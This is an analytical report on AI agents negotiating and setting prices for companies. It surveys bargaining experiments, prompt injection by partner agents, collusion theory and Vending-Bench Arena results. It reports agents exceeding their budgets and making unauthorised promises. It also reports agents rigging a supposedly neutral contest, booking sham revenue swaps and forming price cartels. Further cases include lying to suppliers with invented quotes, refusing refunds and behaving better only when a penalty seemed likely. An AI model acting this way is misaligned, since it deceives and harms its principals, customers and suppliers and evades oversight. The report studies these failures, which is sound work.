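Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested whether agents keep to the simplest limit a mandate can contain. They told each buyer's agent to reject any deal above a set budget and each seller's agent to reject any deal below the wholesale cost. The agents bargained for up to 30 rounds over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. The retail prices were real, but GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs.

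Nine models played both roles against every model, including themselves, at five budget levels, for a total of more than 20,000 negotiations. The highest budget was 20% above the retail price and the lowest was 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have ended the negotiation without a deal. The study therefore tests whether agents refuse a deal when they should, which Liang and Xu's supply-chain game could not test because a profitable deal always existed there.

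| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so these averages understate the risk for a company with a tight budget. Sellers were also most likely to sell below cost when the buyer's budget was lowest. At that budget, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of below-cost sales reached almost 18.5%, and even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at the other four budgets, occasionally did.

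An agent that bargains well does not necessarily respect its mandate. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, but it exceeded its budget far more often than GPT-4o-mini. A retailer that chose a model by the discounts it achieved would miss these overruns. As a seller, however, GPT-4o-mini went below cost about four times as often as o3. It also had the highest rate of loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study, where the agent had to work out an expected profit rather than compare a price with a budget.

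A simple price check in ordinary program code would catch every breach in the table, but not an agent that bargains badly within its limit. When buyers had a budget 20% above the retail price, some of them paid more than retail. Often the seller asked about the budget early in the conversation, and many buyers revealed it, though they had been instructed not to unless necessary. The seller then moved its offer towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way, but the other four models did.

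Agents with large budgets also bargained less, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Part of that gap probably exists because a buyer with a small budget can stay within it only by getting a large discount. Still, the overpayments suggest that an agent may treat its limit as an acceptable price. A retailer could tell its agent to aim for $88 and have a separate program enforce the $100 limit, so that the language model never sees it. Some weaker models had the opposite problem and kept asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its minimum.

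Zhu and colleagues also measured the financial cost of using a weaker model. Their baseline had DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, and they replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of the Qwen models. The weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and the weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The paper describes the sellers' result as lower earnings, but these are differences in price, and a seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. If the packaging supplier's agent settled for $81 instead of $90, the price would be 10% lower, but the supplier's gain over its $80 floor would drop from $10 to $1. In Project Deal, a weaker agent cost buyers about as much as sellers, so sellers' heavier losses may be peculiar to Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The average price in that experiment was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably dominate the results.

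None of the nine models came out after April 2025, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. Later evidence suggests that models have become better at respecting numerical limits. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's study made almost no loss-making contracts. But a mandate also limits what an agent may promise, and newer models can still exceed that limit. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiated over which employee would take which task, and those running on Qwen3.8-flash offered favours that nobody had authorised. One turned down a task for its employee and promised that she would send her notes to the colleague who had to do it. Some of these offers were only figures of speech, such as "I'll owe you for this one". In other cases, the agent's written reasoning showed it looking for something to offer on the employee's behalf to make the other side give way.

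A retailer's agent could do the same by promising a larger order next quarter to get the price down to $88. The price would pass every check. The retailer would learn about the promise when the supplier asked for the order.

### Manipulation by the partner agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text, including the retailer's mandate, the record of earlier offers and the latest message from the supplier's agent. Developers label the parts and train models to give the principal's instructions priority, but the model still has to infer from the text which words are instructions, and it can get this wrong. The supplier's agent can exploit this by writing a message that appears to come from the negotiation platform or the retailer's own staff. Similar text could also appear in a product specification or an attached quote.

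"Inject+Voss", the manipulative entry in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, got private information out of other agents in this way. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Michelle Vaccaro concludes that different tactics work against AI agents than against people. A buyer's experience with human salespeople may therefore be a poor guide to which tactics will fool its agent.

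The retailer's $100 limit is the most valuable information its agent could give away, and a negotiating partner doesn't always need a trick to learn it. Many of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment disclosed their budgets when the seller asked. An agent's offers can also reveal its limit. Suppose the retailer's agent starts at $84 and concedes in equal steps over ten rounds, offering $85.60, then $87.20, then $88.80. A supplier's agent that knows the deadline and recognises the pattern can calculate that the last offer will be $100. If it then holds out for $99 and gets it, when the two would otherwise have settled at $90, the leak costs the retailer $9 per unit. The limit is harder to calculate if the steps are irregular or the planned concessions end well short of it.

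The partner can also lie. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any of them might be unreliable. It could detect the lies because the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict a true one. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

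A negotiating agent has a harder task. If the supplier claims that another customer wants the same production slot, the retailer's agent may have no second source to check the claim against.

Most experiments on negotiation also involve only two agents at a time. Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University argue in *multi agent marketplace* (2025) that such constrained settings reveal too little about how agents behave in real markets. In a larger market, an agent is exposed to more attempts at manipulation. If it collects quotes from forty suppliers, it reads text from forty companies, any of which could try to influence it. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to their separate versions of a software project. A message that manipulates a retailer's agent in one negotiation may therefore work in many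 of the retailer's other negotiations.

Making an agent more suspicious can also cause it to fail the company, because an agent that dismisses every unexpected message will ignore a genuine warning that a paper mill has closed. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. One open question is how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

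### Settling at the principals' expense

Two agents can also fail the companies they represent by cooperating too much. Anthropic came across this in August 2026 in an experiment on conflict. It gave three copies of the same model access to a shared machine and asked each to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

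With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to work against each other. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent winning by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic defines as a resolution that all three agents accepted, though in some of these runs one agent had first shut out the others and later reversed this move.

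A truce limits the damage, but whether it serves the principals depends on its terms. In the better cases, the agents realized their instructions conflicted and asked a person to step in. This was the right result because only the people who had given the assignments could choose between them.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language's software performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments as agreed. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, suggested such a contest because it expected to win. In its written reasoning, it looked for criteria that would favour Rust while still appearing neutral. No principal had authorised the contest or allowed its agent to stake the assignment on it.

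Something similar could happen over a delivery date. Suppose the retailer needs its boxes within three weeks and the supplier can't deliver in less than five. The agents might settle on four weeks to close the task. Both would report a completed deal, even though four weeks is too late for the retailer and the supplier can't meet that date.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a second experiment. Clubic reports that 201 employees in six offices used agents to swap books. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless. The other half also had to make sure everyone got a book, and they deliberately accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless agents.

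The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12, six times as much, which fits the pattern in Project Deal. The accuracy of the scores depends on how the books were ranked, and press accounts differ on who ranked them. Clubic says Claude drew up the ranking, whereas NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* says participants supplied ranked lists. If Claude ranked the books, a trade scored as worse may sometimes have given the person a book they would have liked just as much.

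### When generosity is a fault

The cooperative agents in the book exchange did what Anthropic had told them to. Similarly, one participant in Project Deal told Claude he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and hoped to help them try new hobbies. An agent that got a few more dollars out of those colleagues would have served him badly.

Generosity is a fault when the principal has not authorised it and gets nothing for it. If the retailer's agent pays $93 instead of $90 because the supplier's agent says it has missed its target, it is spending the retailer's money on its own idea of fairness. The extra $3 could be well spent if it secured priority during a shortage, or if the retailer had decided to help keep this supplier in business. An agent can't be expected to guess whether either applies, so the mandate should state what the relationship is worth to the company, as it should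 for a week of earlier delivery.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test design in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 run two purchasing desks in one department. One desk has $12,382, about enough for the six items it needs. The other has eight items to buy and no money. The agents can transfer funds, but their brief includes a warning that any money they send to the other desk will be missing from their own purchases. Even then, a gift might be defensible because the money stays within the department, whereas a retailer that overpays its supplier doesn't get the money back.

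A company may struggle to tell a generous agent from a weak one, because both lead to a higher price. It has reason to check, since some agents in Qian and colleagues' trading game and in Liang and Xu's study gave away more than they needed to without being told to be generous.

Human representatives have less freedom than AI agents. An American stockbroker must pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price for a client. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers draw this comparison in their report on the book exchange and suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. For generosity, the test may matter more than the certificate, because an agent that knows its client wants to help a struggling supplier can do so without being disloyal.

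### Copies of one model and agents of rival companies

All the agents in Project Deal, the book exchange and the conflict experiment were Claude models. In the conflict experiment, an agent's three opponents were copies of the same model, so they were likely to find its truce proposal reasonable. Two rival packaging makers might use models from different developers, with instructions that reward winning. Such an opponent could accept a concession that would end a dispute between copies and give nothing in return. The participants in the trading experiments were also colleagues with little at stake, and no company stood to lose an order to a competitor. A 98% truce rate under these conditions is almost no evidence of what rival companies' agents would do.

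*CoffeeBench* (2026) shows how much the partner's model can matter. In this simulated coffee market, the agents of two roasters each had a revenue target. When both ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each agent met its target by booking $30,000 in revenue from the swap, but this left its company no better off and made the company's accounts misleading.

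When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster with the same target, Astra proposed a similar swap on the first day. Sonnet refused because the revenue would have had no economic substance, and the roasters made no trades at inflated prices. The experiment is small, with three runs for some pairings. But pairing different models showed both the offer and the refusal, which a test of either model against itself might have missed.

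## How the agents of competing companies come to collude

A retailer's agent can bargain well and still pay too much if its suppliers' agents have stopped competing. Suppose competition would bring a second packaging maker's quote down to $88, but that maker's agent keeps it at $100. The retailer's agent then has no better offer, so it accepts $91 from the first maker and reports a price $9 below its limit.

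Competitors collude explicitly when they communicate and agree to restrict competition, for example by setting a minimum price or dividing up customers. They collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without an agreement. A retailer buying from them overpays either way, but antitrust law generally requires an agreement for a violation, as Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Competitors can also coordinate through a common supplier, customer or software vendor, which lawyers call hub-and-spoke collusion.

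### The gain from undercutting and the punishment

Rivals can hold a high price without any contract to enforce it. In a simple example, two packaging makers sell identical cartons that cost $10 each to produce. In each round, retailers buy 100 cartons from the cheaper maker, or 50 from each if the prices are equal. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the makers competed for only one round, each would want to undercut the other, and the price would fall to about $10.

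Now suppose they meet every round and both charge $15. Each sells 50 cartons at a margin of $5 and earns $250. If one maker's agent drops its price to $14.99, that maker sells all 100 cartons and earns about $500, while the other sells nothing.

The other maker's agent sees this and can retaliate. Under a strategy called grim trigger, it charges $15 until a rival undercuts it, and $10 in every round after that. The undercutter gains an extra $250 once and loses $250 in each later round.

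Whether that is worth it depends on the undercutter's discount factor δ, the measure of patience from Rubinstein's bargaining model. Keeping the price at $15 is worth

250 + 250δ + 250δ² + … = 250 / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth 500, so collusion holds if 250 / (1 − δ) is at least 500, that is, if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

With *n* sellers, each earns 500/*n* per round at the agreed price, but a seller that undercuts the others still takes the whole market. The condition becomes (500/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ 500, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

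| Sellers | Profit per seller in each round at $15 | Profit from undercutting once | Lowest discount factor at which collusion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | about $500 | 0.50 |
| 3 | $167 | about $500 | 0.67 |
| 5 | $100 | about $500 | 0.80 |
| 8 | $62.50 | about $500 | 0.875 |

Collusion gets harder as sellers join, because each has less to lose by breaking it. Still, software that reprices often can meet these thresholds easily. A company that discounts future money by 10% a year and resets its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round. If this condition were the only one, that would be enough to sustain collusion among thousands of sellers, so other obstacles must matter more in most markets.

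Slow detection makes collusion harder to sustain. If rivals need *k* rounds to notice an undercut, the undercutter earns about $500 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. For two sellers and a delay of seven rounds, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Agents that constantly read each other's public prices remove this delay.

Unequal patience also makes collusion harder. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 values earning $250 in every round at only about $417 in total, so it would rather undercut. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of at least 0.6, could prevent this by letting the impatient one sell 60 of the 100 cartons. But the two would find it difficult to arrive at that split without talking.

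The punishment doesn't have to last forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds at $10 cost the undercutter about $428 in today's money, more than the $250 it gained. A short price war can therefore protect a high price, and a buyer who sees prices fall sharply for a while can't conclude that the sellers are competing.

Even if the condition holds, collusion may never start. The threshold is the same at $12 as at $15, because the margin cancels out, and an agent whose rival charges $10 gains nothing by raising its own price alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games establishes which outcomes can last, but not which one a particular pair of agents will reach. Researchers have to run the agents to find out which outcome they reach.

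### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello ran the best-known early experiment in 2020. They had two programs compete on price using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and gradually estimates how much each one earns in the long run. Both programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. When one undercut the other, the other retaliated by cutting its own price, and both later returned to the high price. Some researchers doubt that this shows coordination, since a program that stops experimenting too early can also get stuck at a high price.

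In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it a record of recent rounds and the notes it had written to itself. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. How far they rose depended on seemingly harmless differences in the prompt's wording. The agents' notes often included concerns about price wars.

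There is also evidence from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee summarises, studied German petrol stations that had a single local competitor. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Price floors by round 3

Language-model agents with a private channel can begin to collude explicitly almost immediately. In August 2026 Anthropic described a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. In round 1, one agent wrote that with the same wholesale price of 10 for everyone, "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

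A message like this solves the problem the theory leaves open, because the agents no longer have to guess which price the others are aiming for. The offer to divide up niches goes further, since sellers that serve different customers have little reason to undercut each other.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical sellers in full competition would also charge identical prices, just above 10. The case for collusion depends on how far above 10 the matched prices stayed, which Anthropic's brief account of the game doesn't include. The evidence of collusion is therefore much stronger for the version with a private channel.

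Anthropic attributes the result to the similarity of the agents, which can make the competition between them disappear. But similarity doesn't always favour collusion, because copies of one model may also break an agreement together. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

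### Which differences between agents matter

Real competitors rarely use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether collusion survives when agents differ. The selling agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and could not communicate. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but did not know how demand worked. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which its prompt told it to maximise profit. In a separate test, they gave one agent less access than the other to its competitor's past prices.

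| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
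| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted agent has little reason not to undercut its rival, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish undercutting. Keppo and colleagues also checked that the agents understood the task. In one-off versions of the market, the agents' prices came within 5% of the monopoly and competitive prices that theory predicts.

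The paper concludes that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupts collusion entirely, because the two never settled into sustained coordination within 1,000 rounds. But when the program kept learning, prices were still 8% above the competitive level, so customers would pay more even without sustained coordination. That increase was slightly larger than with unequal data, a case the paper counts as medium collusion.

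The jump to 36% with three sellers seems to contradict the theory. Part of the jump may come from how the figure is calculated, since the competitive price usually falls when another seller enters, which makes the same price a larger percentage above it. Three agents also took longer to coordinate than two, and five did not come to collude within the experiment.

Lee compared models from different providers, whereas Keppo and colleagues compared only models of different sizes. He used the cheapest current model from each of four providers, with reasoning set as low as possible: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Four sellers competed in each market. Lee tested 11 combinations: four in which all the sellers used the same model, six in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and one in which every seller used a different model. He ran each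 combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The agents could see all four prices from the last 20 rounds but could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention competitors' strategies.

Customers in this market have some preference between the sellers' products, so a seller that undercuts the others doesn't win every customer. The unit cost is 1.00, the competitive price is 1.33, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 2.05. At 2.05, each seller earns 0.20 per round. If one drops its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each, the same as under full competition. A discount factor of about 0.54 is enough to make that price cut unprofitable, whereas four sellers of identical cartons would need 0.75.

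Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured, from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the joint maximum. Markets with only Claude agents reached 79%, those with only Gemini agents 72% and those with only DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of the extra profit, but their customers didn't benefit either. The GPT agents' prices never settled and drifted above even the level that would maximize joint profit, so high that too many customers bought nothing.

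Mixing models in a market made no significant difference to collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the same models' single-model markets, and markets that included Claude were less so. Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept them highest, whereas Claude opened lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment Lee discusses, also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

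In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other collusive models priced a few cents below Gemini and took some of its customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. If two packaging makers used Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agent might do most to keep up the price the retailer pays, while the DeepSeek agent's company collected most of the extra profit. An investigator who looked only for the company that gained would suspect the wrong agent of raising the price.

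These rankings may not carry over to the providers' flagship models, or even to the same models with reasoning turned on. Lee's study does show that using a different vendor from one's competitors doesn't by itself prevent collusion. It also suggests why Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller model still raised prices by 21%. The difference between the models gave each a role, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

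Bichler and colleagues studied only the market in which collusion is hardest, where the cheapest seller takes every customer. They first tested all 28 pairings of seven conventional learning algorithms, including each algorithm with itself. After ten million rounds, 25 pairings had reached the competitive region. Language-model agents could do better for their owners, but the outcome depended on how the researchers connected the model to the market.

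In one setup, the model read the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a single price in every round. Two such agents kept prices high. In the other, the model read only a summary of its results every 25 rounds and assigned a probability to each possible price. Ordinary software then drew the prices from those probabilities until the next update. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price. The second setup also needs far fewer calls to the model, which matters to a company that sells cheap goods.

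The set-ups differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters most. Bichler and colleagues suspect that an agent can more easily establish a high price as a convention when it can see its rival's past prices and names one price at a time. This fits Keppo and colleagues' result with unequal data.

Mixed set-ups again produced a leader and a follower. One agent posted a very high price. The other could not see that price but learned how high it could go while still undercutting it. The leader occasionally cut its price briefly to win some sales, then raised it again. Both companies could keep prices above cost this way, though neither settled on a fixed price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They add that an auditor who checks only the prompt and the model could miss the cause of the high prices.

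A company also has a reason to adopt such agents before any collusion starts. Conventional learning algorithms take a long time to find good prices, and language-model agents made money by undercutting these algorithms while the algorithms were still learning. The advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could also learn from their rival's prices.

### Vending machines at the same address

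In the pricing games, an agent does little more than set a price. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has them run a whole business. In its single-agent test *Vending-Bench 2*, a model receives $500 and a vending machine for one simulated year. It looks for wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

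In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so the market resembles the carton example, except that the agents can openly make agreements and then break them.

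In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals for a price-fixing cartel, according to a summary on the website Claude World. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. When rivals ran short of chocolate bars, it sold them some at a large markup.

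Opus 4.6 treated suppliers and customers no better. It told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" while it was buying elsewhere, and got a 40% lower price. It also invented competing price quotes for chips. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., the model was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models.

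Andon Labs found similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including price cartels, false claims about refunds and attempts to dictate a rival's prices by controlling its supplies. Opus 4.8, which it tested in May 2026, still fixed prices and divided up markets, but less often, and Andon Labs found no other deception. In one game the model considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also emailed rivals to threaten a price war, the punishment in the repeated game, if they didn't return to the agreed prices.

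Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, seemingly to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing. Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high, so its better conduct doesn't explain the loss.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a step backwards in June. Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena games and was the only model to propose price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 nevertheless finished last. In one game, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" in its reasoning, but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and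 planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its total emails that were about coordination was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

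In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in six games. According to Inc. Russia, Sol started the first cartel by proposing a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5.

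This undercut resembles the one in the carton example, except that the punishment was too weak to deter it. Sol gained its rival's water customers for a day and then lost one cent of margin on each bottle. To deter Sol, Opus 5 would have had to bring its price much closer to $1.50 for a while.

Opus 5 had the worst record over the six games, though, and proposed or joined cartels in all of them. It broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It offered rivals discounts on wholesale goods in exchange for charging the retail prices it wanted, threatened a price war if they refused, and invented cheaper quotes to bring down its own suppliers' prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that the model recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law,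 but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $110 per game, which is small compared with an average final balance of roughly $7,400.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports on the latest round, four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

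The table lists the two tests separately. Arena balances are comparable only within a round, because each model's result depends on its opponents. The July Arena figures come from TechFeed, which also reports about $3,200 for Kimi K3.

| Model | Arena round | Arena balance | Single-agent balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | about $7,400 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | about $7,000 | $11,182 |
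| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

Opus 5 earned the $11,182 with no rival at its location, although TechRepublic presents the figure as the result of a year of competition. Against rivals, it made about $4,000 less and lost to a model it had beaten in the single-agent test. A retailer that picks a pricing or purchasing agent by its single-agent score could therefore choose the wrong one for a competitive market.

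The September models were less honest with suppliers than with competitors. In one single-agent run, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 also made up quotes, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

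Opus 5.5 refused to refund customers, and Grok 4.7 turned down most refund requests. Grok 4.7 also wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments it had received. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

### How much the prompt explains

One could object that Andon Labs got what it asked for. In the published prompt for the single-agent test, it told the model to maximise profits and added, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". The Arena prompt can put more pressure on the agents. According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, the prompt given to Mythos Preview threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

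The prompt surely contributes, but it can't explain why models in the same game behaved so differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel that Fable 5 proposed, and it made more money. Sol paid refunds in July, while Opus 5 ignored most requests. The single-agent prompt also contains nothing about lying or fixing prices. A company would give a pricing agent roughly the same instruction to maximise profit, and if it forgot to add legal limits, its prompt would be much like Andon Labs'.

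The pricing games also weaken the objection. Lee told his agents only to maximise long-run cumulative profit, with no threat and no mention of a contest, and Claude and Gemini still captured more than 70% of the possible gain from collusion. A milder prompt may reduce lying and broken promises, but agents can collude tacitly without an aggressive one.

A stronger objection is that the models often detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Such behavior may not carry over outside the simulation, just as people can lie in board games without becoming dishonest at work. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson replied, according to Inc. Russia, that people can usually tell a game from real life, but no one has yet shown that current models can. His point is a reason for caution, but it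 doesn't show that the same models would form cartels in a real market.

The Arena also had no working authority. In the July round, agents could report misconduct, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action followed. Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that some models collude less when they expect a penalty. If so, these models would collude less under close supervision than they did in the Arena, though the Arena may be a fair guide to what they do when they expect no one to notice. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model's limits may likewise depend on how easily others could detect an act, rather than on how much harm it does.

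Andon Labs traces such behaviour to training. It thinks models learn to misbehave when their training environment rewards it, then rationalise what they do so that they don't have to think of themselves as bad. Fable 5's talk of market stabilisation fits this explanation, but the Arena can't test it, because Andon Labs sees only how the finished model behaves.

Anthropic's own safety results for Opus 5 sounded much better than the model's record in the Arena. According to TechFeed, the company had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a model can deceive often in one kind of test and still have a low average across many. Opus 5 may do so when it competes for profit for a year without effective supervision.

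The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was narrow. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, but Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Conversely, Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied in Vending-Bench, but Astra arranged sham sales with a copy of itself in the simulated coffee market.

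## Shared suppliers and software as channels for collusion

Rival companies often buy from the same supplier, and each has good reasons to share its plans with that supplier. Suppose the retailer in the packaging example sells gift sets for $30 and usually cuts the price to $25 in November. This year it intends to skip the discount, so it expects to sell fewer sets. Its agent explains this to the supplier's agent to justify a smaller order of boxes. The next day, the supplier's agent bargains with a rival retailer. The supplier has spare capacity, so its agent offers boxes at $86 and mentions that another large customer isn't discounting its gift sets this year.

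Each message had an ordinary commercial purpose, and the two retailers never contacted each other. But the rival still learned something that the retailers' managers could not safely have told each other.

### What the information is worth

Suppose a gift set costs either retailer $20 and shoppers will buy 20,000 sets in total. At equal prices, each retailer sells 10,000. A retailer that discounts alone sells 18,000 and leaves 2,000 for the other. The rival's profit depends on both prices:

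| | First retailer stays at $30 | First retailer discounts to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays at $30 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Rival discounts to $25 | $90,000 | $50,000 |

The rival does best by matching the first retailer, but it has to choose before it knows what the first retailer will do. Let *q* be the probability that the first retailer stays at $30. In thousands of dollars, the rival should stay at $30 too if

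100*q* + 20(1 − *q*) ≥ 90*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

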